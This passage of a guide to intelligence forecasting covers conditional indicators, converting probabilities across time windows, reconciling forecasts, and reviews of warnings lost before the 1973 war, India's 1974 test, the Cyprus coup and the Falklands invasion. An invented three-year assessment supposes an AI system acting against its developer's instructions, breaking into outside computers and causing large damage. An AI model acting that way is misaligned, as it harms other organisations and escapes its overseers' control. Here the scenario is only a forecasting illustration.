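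The platform questions were easy to beat, because people choose them out of interest and nobody had designed them as indicators. There were only eight raters, and they were predicting how their own views would change, which nobody can check until events start to settle the questions. Even the best question left most of the uncertainty unresolved. It also shows that an informative indicator may come late, because a reader who waits for large-scale deaths is too late to prevent them.

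The choice of raters also affects which indicators seem useful. The superforecasters were mostly sceptical of AI extinction and favoured questions about concrete harm. The experts, whose average estimate of extinction was 17%, also cared about whether developers could make advanced AI do what they intended. An assessment written for both groups should include indicators that would change each group's estimates.

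The full method took more than 20 interviews, and its designers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. The forecasting platform Metaculus has posted four of the most informative indicators, each paired with the extinction question, in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Forecasters can revise their answers there as events occur.

### A three-year AI judgement

The following assessment is invented, and so are its probabilities.

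> We issued this assessment on 1 January 2027. We estimate a 15% chance that, by 31 December 2029, an AI system acting against its developer's instructions will cause at least $500 million of damage to other organisations in a single incident. We will measure the damage by the lowest estimate published by a government agency or a major insurer. Our confidence is low because we have few large incidents to learn from. We assume that the leading developers will disclose serious incidents within 90 days and that their most capable models will stay on servers where the developers can switch them off. We will review this judgement in January 2028, or within 30 days if either assumption fails.

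The assessment has three indicators, all due by 31 December 2027.

| Indicator | Chance | Judgement if it happens | Judgement if it does not | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government agency attributes at least $50 million of damage to one such incident | 20% | 35% | 10% | 8 points |
| A developer withdraws a model from sale because it broke into outside computers | 25% | 27% | 11% | 6 points |
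| Independent testers find unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test runs of every leading developer's newest model | 20% | 7% | 17% | about 3 points |

A real version would name the developers and the testers. In each row, the possible revised judgements, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 15%. In the first row, a fifth of 35 plus four-fifths of 10 makes 15. It would be a mistake to write that the incident would raise the judgement to 35% but a quiet year would leave it at 15%, because the average would then be 19%.

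The third indicator is included so that the judgement can also change if models become safer. The first assumption addresses the difficulty the agencies had with Iran. If developers stop disclosing incidents, a year with few reported incidents no longer justifies the lower figures, and the review has to start early.

Readers should not add the rows together. A $50 million incident would probably lead the developer to withdraw the model, so the withdrawal would add little new information. If two indicators occur, the drafters need to make a new estimate.

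### Global Trends

The United States no longer produces Global Trends, its longest-range public intelligence assessment. InsideOver's *Così l'intelligence americana sceglie di non leggere più il mondo* traces the series to 1997. The NIC used it to give each new administration scenarios for the next twenty years. On 20 August 2025 ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation that abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the study every four years. The edition due that year never appeared.

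According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, staff of the then director, Tulsi Gabbard, reviewed the draft and found that it broke analytic standards to promote a political agenda. Former officials gave The New York Times a different explanation, that the material on climate change interfered with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* repeats their account. Outsiders cannot tell whether the draft fell short of the standards without seeing it.

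ODNI still publishes its annual public assessment, but the forecast window is much shorter: the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with threats in the next year, using information available up to 14 March 2026. Readers who want a public US judgement about the next decade now depend largely on which NIEs the government declassifies. Global Trends would not have filled that gap completely, because its scenarios described possible futures without giving odds.

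## How to check whether two judgements conflict

A set of scenarios without odds cannot conflict with a daily report, because no event would count against it. Two forecasts with odds can conflict only if they are about the same question. A reader can find out whether they conflict by checking six things in order. The probability words come late in the list because the reader needs to know what each probability refers to before comparing them.

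The pairs below are invented and continue the example of Northland's missiles.

| Is it the same... | Frequent report | Long-range assessment | Why both can be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| event? | Northland will probably launch a missile this year | A missile test this year is unlikely | The assessment covers only missiles with a range above 5,000 kilometres |
| threshold of severity? | Border fighting this year is likely | Border fighting this year is very unlikely | The assessment counts only fighting that kills at least 1,000 people |
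| forecast window? | The chance of a test is 2% | The chance of a test is 25% | The first figure covers a month and the second a year |
| set of conditions? | The chance of a test is 50% if Northland leaves the arms talks | The chance of a test is 25% | Northland will probably stay in the talks |
| meaning of the probability words? | A test is possible | A test is unlikely | Both drafters had about 30% in mind |
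| date of evidence? | The chance of a test is 35% | The chance of a test is 25% | The drafters of the assessment finished in January, before the technician at the Arden range came forward |

Two judgements about different events can still conflict, because an event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) compares a flood anywhere in North America that kills at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years with such a flood after an earthquake has made a dam collapse. The dam flood cannot be more likely, because it would also count as a flood. But it makes a better story, and Tetlock warns forecasters against mistaking a good story for a probable one. Similarly, if a daily report gives a 30% chance of a test from the Arden range this year, and an assessment gives 20% for a test from anywhere in Northland,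 at least one figure is wrong or out of date. Nor can fighting that kills at least 1,000 people be more likely than fighting that kills at least ten, or a test by June more likely than a test by December.

Severity is hard to compare when drafters express it in adjectives. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote a 1992 NIE on South Africa, whose drafters thought that factional violence and the African National Congress's suspension of talks had dealt the negotiations a serious but not fatal blow. This would have been compatible with a daily report that the talks had broken down or one that they were about to resume. If the drafters had defined "fatal", for example as no meeting within twelve months, a reader could have told whether later news contradicted the estimate.

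People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a forecast. In a 1975 National Intelligence Estimate on Cuba, the agencies judged that there was a better-than-even chance that partially easing US sanctions would be enough to bring Fidel Castro into substantive negotiations. An analyst who thought negotiations unlikely would not necessarily have disagreed. Suppose an easing was 20% likely, and the chance of negotiations was 55% with it and 5% without it. The overall chance of negotiations would then have been 15% (0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5%).

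Readers interpret probability words so differently that different wording is weak evidence of disagreement. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which the middle half of people's readings of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. It also describes how, in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took it to mean something better. Most people also infer a higher probability from "a good chance" of being assaulted than from "a good chance" of rain, so an item about war can sound more certain than one about trade even when the drafters had the same odds in mind.

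Official probability scales help only if both documents use the same one. The 2007 Iran estimate had its own scale, on which Friedman and Zeckhauser place "very likely" at perhaps 75%, whereas on ODNI's 2015 scale the phrase means at least 80%.

The best way to find out what a drafter meant by a word is to ask. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) showed people intelligence-style statements and asked for the best, lowest and highest plausible figure for each. One statement called it likely that China would take over a shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014. Drafters could be asked for the same three figures for their own judgements. If one analyst uses "possible" to mean 15 to 35% and another uses "unlikely" to mean 20 to 40%, they may not disagree.

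The last check depends on the cut-off date for evidence, which can be weeks before publication. Mellers and Tetlock's research team, the Good Judgment Project, gave older forecasts less weight when it combined predictions in the US government's forecasting tournaments. The team also found that how often people updated was the strongest behavioural predictor of their accuracy. If two judgements differ only because one was made without the other's evidence, the newer one updates the older one and does not conflict with it. The reader can then use Bayesian updating to decide how far the new evidence should move the old figure.

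If two judgements still differ after all six checks, the drafters disagree. The State Department's bureau and the other agencies disagreed in this way about Iran's uranium, since they were answering the same question from largely the same evidence. Averaging their answers would have hidden the bureau's reason for expecting delay, which was the useful part.

### Converting one window into another

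Comparing a 2% chance this month with a 25% chance this year takes some arithmetic. It starts from the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Call the hazard rates for successive periods *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on up to *h*ₙ. The chance of a quiet first period is 1 − *h*₁. The chance that the first two are both quiet is (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂), because *h*₂ already assumes that nothing happened in the first. Multiplying in this way for all *n* periods gives the chance that the event never happens, and the chance that it happens at some point is the remainder:

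*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × ... × (1 − *h*ₙ).

If the hazard rate is the same in every period, this shortens to *P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Twelve monthly chances of 3% therefore give 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31% for the year. Adding the twelve figures would give 36%, which is too high because it double-counts the years in which the event would happen in two different months. With larger hazards, adding can give a total above 100%. *Cognitive Biases*, a chapter of Dworkin and Steinhardt's forecasting course, uses the example of a 15% chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 4 in the San Francisco Bay Area in the next month. If the months are independent, the chance for a year is about 86%, whereas adding would give 180%.

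The formula for converting an annual probability *P* to a monthly probability *h* is *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). An annual chance of 10% implies about 0.9% a month, so an analyst who writes "less than 1% this month" agrees with a colleague who wrote "10% this year". The table assumes a constant hazard.

| One month | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 2.6% | 10% | 27% |
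| 3% | 9% | 31% | 67% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 84% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 98% |

The words change along with the numbers, as they did in Kent's U-2 example. On ODNI's scale, a 5% chance for the month is "remote", and the matching 46% for the year is "roughly even".

Stating risks as numbers and converting them to the same period matters most when the probabilities are small. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that Cold War estimates regularly rated the risk of a Soviet attack as low without giving a number, although a risk of 1% a year would have called for very different policy from a risk of 0.01%. Over forty years, the cumulative risk is about 33% in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

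### How badly people judge windows

Few people make these adjustments by instinct. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community ran four annual forecasting tournaments, in which the Good Judgment Project collected more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on over 500 questions. Each year the project gave the most accurate 2% the title "superforecasters". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that forecasters would show "scope insensitivity", which he knew from experiments in which people cared roughly as much about 2,000 threatened birds as about 200,000. He expected forecasters who were asked whether a government would fall to weigh the arguments for and against its survival but hardly notice how long it had to survive.

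Barbara Mellers tested this in several studies. In one, she and her colleagues asked randomly chosen forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months. Each forecaster saw only one version, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other. Mellers and her colleagues did the same with superforecasters.

| | Within three months | Within six months |
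|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% |

If the risk stayed constant, a 40% chance that Assad would fall within three months would mean a 64% chance within six. The regular forecasters' answers are consistent only if the risk nearly vanished halfway through. Out of 100 cases, Assad would survive the first three months in 60 and fall during the next three in only one of those 60, so the risk would drop from 40% to under 2%. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk of 15% in the first three months and, if he survived them, about 11% in the next three, which is quite plausible for a regime that had just come through a dangerous period.

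The Assad result is extreme. In the other examples Mellers and her colleagues studied, regular forecasters adjusted for the window, but by too little. Tetlock reports that they also struggled to distinguish six months from twelve. In their 2017 paper, Mellers and her colleagues list sensitivity to scope among the skills that superforecasters acquired, so practice may help. The forecasters in these tests were volunteers, so intelligence analysts might do better or worse.

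This bias can produce a false conflict or hide a real one. If an analyst writes 20% in a monthly report while thinking of the coming year, the figure implies a 93% chance for the year and seems to contradict an assessment that gives 20% for the year. If the analyst did mean the month, the two forecasts are far apart, but they look consistent because both documents give 20%. Dworkin and Steinhardt advise forecasters to estimate several windows and check that they fit, or to pick the window they have the best intuition for. For example, an analyst who knows how many missile tests happen per year should start from the year and convert. They also suggest asking "why X and not 5X?" of any figure.

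### Forecasts with a deadline

A forecast for a fixed period should fall as the period runs out. Suppose an analyst gives a 55% chance that a government will collapse within 18 weeks. The chance of survival is 45%, which at a constant hazard means a 4.3% risk of collapse each week. After twelve quiet weeks, six remain, a third of the original period. The chance of surviving them is the cube root of 0.45, or about 77%, so the forecast should be about 23%. By the same calculation, it should be 41% after six quiet weeks and 12% after fifteen.

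The estimate can fall even if the analyst thinks the government is no safer than before. An analyst who still gives 55% after twelve quiet weeks has become much more worried, because the weekly risk would have to be 12.5% to produce that figure. Comparing the two percentages alone therefore doesn't show whether the analyst's judgement has changed. US analysts have to explain whether a judgement is consistent with earlier ones, and here one sentence is enough: "The estimate has fallen from 55% to 23% because 12 of the 18 weeks have passed."

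The drafter of the Northland item overlooked this. The January estimate was a 25% chance of a test by the end of the year. By 3 May a third of the year had passed without one, so at a constant hazard the January estimate implied a chance of about 17% for the rest of the year. The technician's report moved the estimate from 17% to 35%, nearly twice the rise that the item described. By staying at 25%, the navy's analysts had also raised their estimate, unless they had always expected the test late in the year. The item's other figure is correct, since 35% by the end of December implies about 10% by 30 June.

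If drafters renew a forecast for "the next twelve months" with each issue, its window moves forward each time, so the figure stays the same when the hazard is constant. But a forecast for a calendar year, or one with a fixed end such as the British assessment of AI and cyber threats to 2027, covers less time with every month that passes. Before comparing such a forecast with this morning's report, the reader has to adjust it for the time remaining.

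### When the hazard rate changes

The short formula assumes that the hazard is the same every month. When the risk depends on the date, the long formula is the one to use, because it has a separate hazard for each period.

Elections are the clearest case of a risk that is spread unevenly over time. Suppose a president has a 1% chance of losing office in each of eleven months and a 20% chance in the twelfth, when there is an election. The chance for the year is about 28%. If the president is still in office after six months, a forecaster who assumed the same risk every month would put the chance for the rest of the year at 15%. The correct figure is 24%, because the election is still to come.

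Attacks often come in clusters, because a group that has just struck still has its people and weapons, and others may copy it. If the usual risk is 1% a week, the chance of an attack in the next year is 41%. Suppose one attack raises the risk of another to 10% a week for two weeks, after which the risk returns to normal. The forecast for the coming week is then ten times higher, but the forecast for the coming year rises only to 51%. An urgent warning in a daily report and a modest revision to an annual assessment would therefore both be right.

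The release of an AI model can also change the hazard suddenly, because many people gain a new capability at once and may find its dangerous uses before the developer does. Three months without a serious incident are some evidence about the models already in use, but much weaker evidence about one due next month. A forecaster can estimate one hazard for ordinary weeks and another for the weeks after a release, although both estimates will be rough without a good record of earlier releases.

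The short formula can also overstate the yearly risk when the analyst does not know the hazard. Suppose the analyst gives a 3% monthly figure because Northland seems equally likely to have no test programme or one with a 6% monthly risk. A 6% monthly risk gives a 52% chance over a year, so the analyst's yearly figure should be half of that, or 26%, rather than the 31% the short formula gives. Each quiet month makes it more likely that there is no programme, which lowers the estimated risk for later months. The analyst therefore cannot justifiably commit in advance to reporting 3% for twelve months.

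Assad's fall shows that assuming a constant hazard can mislead. He stayed in power for at least nine years after the tournament tests. If the superforecasters' 15% had applied to every three months of that period, his chance of lasting that long would have been about 1 in 350. Nobody meant the figure to apply for so long, and the hazard must have fallen a great deal. Then, in late November 2024, rebels overran Aleppo. *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (2024), a question that a user named rjfmgy posted on the site Good Judgment Open, opened on 2 December with possible answers extending into the following year. Its closing date was 7 December, because he was gone by then. A long-range assessment based on his years of survival would have given little warning, and a daily report that contradicted it that week would have deserved more trust.

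### Counts of incidents

For events that happen many times a year, such as cyberattacks, analysts forecast how many will occur, and the forecast for the year has to equal the sum of the quarterly forecasts. Statisticians call forecasts that agree in this way coherent. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) cites forecasts of Australian domestic tourism that agree at six time scales, from monthly to annual, and across regions, zones, states and the whole country.

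Suppose one office forecasts 12 incidents in each quarter, for a total of 48, and another forecasts 40 for the year. The bottom-up solution is to accept 48 and discard the annual forecast. The top-down solution is to discard the quarterly forecasts and divide the 40 incidents among the quarters.

Inverse-variance weighting uses both, and gives more weight to whichever forecast has been more reliable. The variance is the average squared error, after allowing for any consistent bias. Say it is 4 for each quarterly forecast, so a typical miss is about 2 incidents, and 9 for the annual forecast, a typical miss of about 3. If the quarterly errors are independent, their variances add up to 16 for the year. Each total then has a weight of one divided by its variance:

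(48/16 + 40/9) ÷ (1/16 + 1/9) ≈ 42.9.

The combined estimate is closer to 40 because the annual forecast has the smaller variance. If the two offices' errors are also independent of each other, the combined estimate has a variance of about 5.8, lower than that of either the annual forecast or the quarterly total. The quarterly forecasts must then fall so that they add up to the combined estimate. They are equally uncertain, so each falls by the same amount, to 10.7.

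The general method handles any number of time scales at once. *Dynamic Temporal Reconciliation by Reinforcement learning* (2022) sets out the least-squares formula, which for the whole set of forecasts is

reconciled forecasts = *S*(*S*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*S*)⁻¹*S*ᵀ*W*⁻¹ × original forecasts.

Here *S* is a table of ones and zeros that records which quarters belong to which total, and *W* contains the variances and covariances of the forecast errors. The formula finds the coherent set of forecasts that changes the originals least, with heavier penalties for changing the reliable ones. Ordinary least squares, the simplest version, treats every forecast as equally reliable and gives an annual figure of 41.6. Weighted least squares accounts for the different variances and gives 42.9 again. Generalised least squares also allows for correlated errors.

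That last refinement matters for threats because an analyst who fails to notice a new criminal group in spring will probably still be undercounting its attacks in autumn. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022) notes that people who reconcile forecasts across time scales generally assume the errors are unrelated. If each pair of quarterly errors instead has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the quarterly total is 40 rather than 16, and the combined forecast drops to 41.5. Four forecasts by one analyst, like four reports from one defector, therefore give less information than they seem to.

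The analyst also has to supply *W*, normally from a record of past errors. An office that has forecast burglaries every month for ten years has such a record, but nobody has one for the first use of a nuclear weapon in a new war or for a catastrophe caused by AI. An analyst could put guesses into the formula and get a precise answer, but that precision would come from the guesses rather than from a record.

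Forecasters have little track record on long-range questions, even about ordinary political events. In his earlier study of political experts, Tetlock found that accuracy fell as events became more distant, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and what they were predicting. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) explains that the study provided no direct evidence on whether forecasts beyond three to five years are futile. A few small exercises covered longer periods, and the last of those forecasts cannot be scored until 2097.

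A good short-range record might be a substitute if it predicted long-range accuracy. To find out whether it does, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered short-, medium- and long-range questions about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts had performed equally well overall. That result gives no general reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts, and the link between short-range and long-range accuracy will stay unknown until the later questions have answers too.

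Even with good variances, reconciliation can only make forecasts agree with one another. Quarterly forecasts of 12 attacks each are coherent with an annual forecast of 48, but they will all be wrong if a new group doubles the number of attacks. The daily articles on Iraq's nuclear programme agreed with the estimate of October 2002, and both were wrong.

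## How long-range warnings were lost in 1973, 1974 and 1982

Analysts can reject an earlier judgement, or stop thinking about it, and still write a later one that passes every check for consistency with it. This happened in Washington before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Analysts also stopped taking earlier warnings into account before India's nuclear test in May 1974, the Greek-backed coup in Cyprus that July, and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982.

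Official reviewers investigated all four cases. The three American reviews came from a small office on the staff that helped the director of central intelligence oversee the agencies. The office completed seven post-mortems between December 1973 and September 1975. Richard Shryock's *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* is the main account of the series. Shryock had much of the responsibility for the programme and hoped that someone would revive it. He no longer had access to the reviews, so he worked largely from memory and press reports. Declassified papers support the main points of his account of 1973, but his details on India and Cyprus need more caution.

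### The Arab-Israeli war, October 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. By the spring of 1973 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was moving troops and threatening to fight for the Sinai. The agencies gave their standing judgement in an NIE of 17 May, the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973). They thought substantial fighting was unlikely "in the next few weeks", because Sadat probably meant his threats to make the United States put pressure on Israel. He would have two more opportunities in June, at a UN debate and a US-Soviet summit. If neither gave him anything useful, the agencies expected the danger to rise, though not necessarily to the point where war was probable.

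The drafters thought Sadat might attack even if he could not win. If he went to war, they wrote, it would be "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains".

On 31 May Roger Merrick, the Egypt desk officer in the State Department's intelligence bureau, went further and wrote that there was a "better than even bet" of war "by autumn". He thought Sadat had run out of diplomatic options and would fight to draw the great powers into negotiations. He also foresaw prolonged oil embargoes. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that searched for the memorandum for fifteen years before publishing it, reports that the department's Near East office rejected the forecast.

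Later reports were much more reassuring about what Egypt and Syria could or would dare to do. In July a joint study by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency stated flatly that the Egyptian army could not cross the Suez Canal in force. By September, though, informants were describing preparations for an attack. CIA historian Matthew Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes a CIA report of 29 September about a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions, on a front 80 kilometres wide. Brigade commanders already had their orders. Another report that month described the Syrian troop movements as preparations for war disguised as training.

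Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, asked whether the CIA believed its Syrian informant. According to NHPR's *The CIA And The Hazards Of Middle East Forecasting*, senior Middle East analyst Richard Kovar and his colleagues replied that an attempt to retake the Golan had "no hope of success" and would cripple the Syrian army. Their reply addressed whether an attack would be wise, rather than Kissinger's question of whether the plan was real.

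On 4 October 1973 the Watch Committee reported that major hostilities were "unlikely for the immediate future". The next day CIA analysts acknowledged that the exercises in Egypt might be larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but did not think they were preparations for an offensive. In the 6 October bulletin, they wrote that an attack made "little sense" for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. Egypt and Syria attacked that day. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and Syrian troops broke into the Golan before Israel drove both armies back.

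#### Could both judgements have been right?

On the numbers alone, an analyst who fully agreed with Merrick could still have called war unlikely in any given week. If his "better than even" meant a 55% chance over the 18 weeks to the attack, and the risk was the same each week, it was about 4% a week.

His forecast window was also unclear. If "by autumn" meant before autumn began, the window closed two weeks before the war and the forecast was strictly wrong. Merrick said in 1998 that he had meant a better-than-even chance within six months. In that case the risk was about 3% a week, and eight weeks of the window remained on 4 October.

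The October reports would be defensible on the arithmetic if their drafters had thought that war was likely that year but not that week. But the reports argued that an attack would be suicidal for Syria, which would have been just as true in November or the following spring, as long as Israel remained stronger. The argument therefore counted against Merrick's whole forecast, not just the next few days of it. By Shryock's account, most analysts did believe that war was probably inevitable sooner or later, but their reasoning did not explain how it could start.

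Merrick and the NIE had already explained why Sadat might begin a war he expected to lose. Even a lost war could force the United States and the Soviet Union to intervene. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a summary of its declassified papers, states that the agency's analysis did not explore this possibility. That fits the October bulletins, but the NIE had raised the possibility in May. Anyone who dismissed it in October needed to explain what had changed. The main change was that diplomacy had stalled over the summer, and both spring documents gave a stalemate as a reason to expect war.

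The spring reasoning was also right about Sadat's political gains. By 19 October, before the fighting had ended, the CIA was reporting that the war had greatly strengthened his position in Egypt and the Arab world.

#### The reviewers' explanation

The reviewers read everything relevant that the agencies had published between May and early October, along with thousands of raw reports, and interviewed scores of officers and readers. They concluded that the information had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", but that the analysts' conclusions had been "starkly" wrong. They traced the error to the analysts' reasoning that Arab leaders were rational and so would not launch an attack that would end in disaster.

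The reviewers called the neglect of Merrick's memorandum "a case of wisdom lost", but Shryock admits that they never found a satisfactory explanation for it. Merrick, however, recalled that his bureau and the Near East office went on arguing about the forecast until the war began, and that Kissinger tried to get them to reconcile their views. The finished reports did not mention this dispute. The reviewers looked for any official analytical statement resembling a warning and found none. The closest was an unofficial briefing that one analyst gave to a handful of officials a few days before the attack and never wrote down.

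Historians still disagree about which step in the analysts' reasoning failed. Rezk's *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* argues that American and British officials understood Sadat's intentions very well and that their misconceptions about Egypt's military capability mattered more. The July study supports that view. Sadat's plan looked much more reckless to someone who thought his army could not cross the canal. But errors about intentions and capability are hard to separate. A leader who wants negotiations needs only a limited success, and analysts who were asking whether the Arabs could win decisively had little reason to ask whether Egypt could manage something smaller.

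### India's nuclear test, May 1974

About a year and a half before India's test, the agencies completed an NIE on the spread of nuclear weapons. In Shryock's paraphrase, the drafters judged that India could explode a nuclear device at almost any time and might do so.

Until then, reports on India's nuclear capabilities and intentions had arrived fairly steadily. After the NIE, the reports almost stopped, and analysts wrote less about the subject in their periodicals and memoranda. In the last months before the test, the analysts did not mention that one was possible. India exploded its device in May 1974, and the director of central intelligence, William Colby, wanted to know why nobody had warned him.

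The reviewers, who reported in July, thought the agencies had "perhaps" felt that the NIE fulfilled their duty and that they could now relax. They suggested that policymakers might have lost interest too. They also pointed out that India had already done the technical work and only a political decision remained, which collectors looking for technical progress were unlikely to learn of. The reviewers urged the agencies to change what they collected in countries close to having a bomb, and Shryock recalled that this had some effect.

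The later reports did not contradict the NIE, so a check for conflict would have found no problem. But a reader could easily have been reassured by the lack of reporting on a test. There would have been fewer reports if India had been less likely to test, but also if collectors had stopped asking. A drafter can only tell which was true by finding out how much effort the collectors were still making.

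The wording of the judgement made this worse. If it had read "a 20% chance by the end of 1973" instead of "at almost any time", somebody would have had to decide in January 1974 whether to renew, raise or lower the figure.

### The coup in Cyprus, July 1974

In late 1973 Dimitrios Ioannidis became the most powerful man in Greece's military government. US analysts soon noticed his interest in *enosis*, the union of Cyprus with Greece, and expected it to cause trouble with Turkey. They were still issuing warnings in June 1974.

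In early July they kept covering the subject, but began to imply in the daily publications that American officials need not worry about a crisis in the near future. They gave prominence to a report that Ioannidis would not move against Cyprus soon, although they said it came from an "untested source". On 15 July Greece sponsored a coup that overthrew the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded within a week.

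The reviewers offered several possible explanations in January 1975. A dispute over the Aegean seabed had flared up in late June and taken up much of the analysts' attention. Analysts may also have welcomed the untested source because they did not want to believe their own fears. And they may have assumed, as they had with Sadat, that a rational leader would hold back, since a Greek move on Cyprus by Ioannidis risked war with Turkey, American anger and perhaps Soviet intervention.

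Several officials objected to the review. One national intelligence officer argued that nobody should expect estimates to predict the date of a coup. Shryock agreed, but replied that the reviewers had criticised the analysts for suggesting that no coup was coming soon, which was in effect a forecast, and a wrong one. He wrote that if the analysts were right to warn in June, they should have warned in July too.

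An analyst who gives a correct warning in June may learn something in July that justifies a lower estimate of the risk. But the Cyprus analysts changed their message on too little evidence. One untested source said that Ioannidis would wait, and a Greek officer preparing a coup would have had good reason to spread the same story.

The mistake may not have done much harm. According to Shryock, policymakers did not relax in July, partly because some did not know what the analysts were saying and others did not care.

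### The Falkland Islands, April 1982

Britain and Argentina had disputed the sovereignty of the Falklands for generations. In July 1981 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that Argentina would rather get the islands by negotiation than by force. But the committee saw a high risk of more forcible measures if the Argentine government concluded there was no hope of a peaceful transfer. Argentina might then act swiftly and without warning, and the committee could not discount a full-scale invasion.

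Over the following months, officials more than once considered revising the assessment and decided they did not need to. Meanwhile, the conditions it described were getting closer to being met. A new junta under General Leopoldo Galtieri took power in December. In January 1982 Argentina demanded monthly negotiations with a one-year deadline, and newspapers in Buenos Aires began to discuss the use of force. After talks in New York at the end of February, Argentina publicly reserved the right to end the negotiations and choose another course. On 19 March a party of Argentine scrap-metal workers landed without permission on the British island of South Georgia. Argentina invaded the Falklands on 2 April.

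A committee of privy counsellors under Lord Franks published its *Falkland Islands Review*, usually called the Franks Report, in January 1983. The committee concluded that the government could not have foreseen that the invasion would come when it did, because the junta had decided so late, and did not blame the government for the junta's decision. But it found the intelligence machinery too passive. The members were surprised that the events of early 1982 had not prompted a fresh assessment. They thought officials had given too little weight to the Argentine press campaign and diplomatic signs, compared with secret intelligence.

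The two halves of this verdict are compatible. No one could have detected the junta's final decision before the junta made it. But according to the July 1981 assessment, the danger depended on whether Argentina still had hope of a negotiated transfer, and officials could have followed that through newspapers and diplomatic notes. A fresh assessment in early March might have put the risk for 1982 much higher without anyone knowing the date.

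### Four ways to lose a warning

The four cases involved different mistakes, although several of them occurred together.

Analysts forget a warning when nothing in their routine makes them look at it again. The CIA was unusually disrupted in 1973, because Colby had just begun to reorganise its estimating process and several of its most knowledgeable Middle East specialists had moved to other work. The memorandum was still available, and Joseph Sisco, then a senior State Department official, recalled that officials went back to their files and reread it when the war broke out.

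An easy remedy is to require each report to name the earlier assessment it relies on. The 4 October Watch Report contained the phrase "we continue to believe", which tied it to earlier reassurances. If the drafters had also had to name the NIE of 17 May, they would have found that the NIE's judgement of "unlikely" covered only a few weeks in the spring.

**False alarms.** Sadat had called 1971 the "year of decision", but it passed without a war. The State Department telegram *Likelihood of Middle East Hostilities*, from the American diplomatic mission in Cairo, mentions several indications that he had told visitors he would attack in June or July 1973, though the diplomats thought he was mainly trying to influence Washington. No attack came in those months either. Analysts' short-range forecasts were also proving correct. On 5 May, CIA analysts doubted in *Middle East Military Situation*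 (1973) that Sadat would try a major operation within six weeks. Ten days later, in *WSAG Meeting on Mid East Tensions* (1973), Harold Saunders of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger that Egypt's mock air raids and civil defence exercises did not amount to practical steps towards war.

Three false alarms are poor evidence that the next threat is empty. If Sadat was serious in three separate crises, and each had a one in four chance of leading to war, there was still a 42% chance that all three would pass quietly. A run of correct weekly forecasts doesn't prove much either. Someone who wrote "no attack this week" every week from 31 May would have been right 18 times before being wrong once.

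To guard against this, an analyst can record why each alarm ended. If Egypt held back in May because it was waiting for the June summit, the quiet that followed was no reason to think it wouldn't attack in October. If it held back because its army was not ready, the analyst should have asked how the training was going.

American analysts expected Israel to know if an attack was coming, and Israeli intelligence officers kept assuring them that none was. Charles Allen, who helped write the Watch Report, later said that the vigour of the Israeli replies had a tremendous effect on the CIA's assessments. The Israelis were relying on a preconception about when Arab states would go to war, which became known in Israel as "the concept". Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) describes it as the main reason for their failure. Even Ray Cline, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau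 and had signed Merrick's memorandum, said afterwards that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves" (quoted in the National Security Archive's collection of documents on the war).

The agreement between the two services was therefore weak confirmation. Rereading an earlier assessment will not help if its drafters shared the assumption. Before 1982, British officials expected Argentina to escalate in an orderly way, cutting off services to the islands before using force. An analyst who suspects such an assumption can write a paragraph from the other government's point of view, explaining what it might gain from a move that looks foolish from outside. The 1973 reviewers recommended a systematic way to present the views of devil's advocates. Shryock noted that this was their only recommendation that directly addressed preconceptions.

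A good long-range assessment can make a subject feel closed, so that agencies stop looking at it. The NIE on nuclear proliferation may have had this effect with India. British officials did ask whether the July 1981 assessment still held, but they seem to have asked only whether it was wrong, and they left it alone because it wasn't. It would have been more useful to ask whether its conditions were closer to being met. Even a review date and a list of triggers will not help unless a named person has to act on them.

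### After the failure, an alarm

The opposite mistake followed in February 1975. The heads of the US agencies were meeting to approve a new NIE on the Arab-Israeli situation when one of them cited very recent reports that seemed to point to war. They changed a key judgement on the spot to warn of a possible Arab attack within days, but no attack came.

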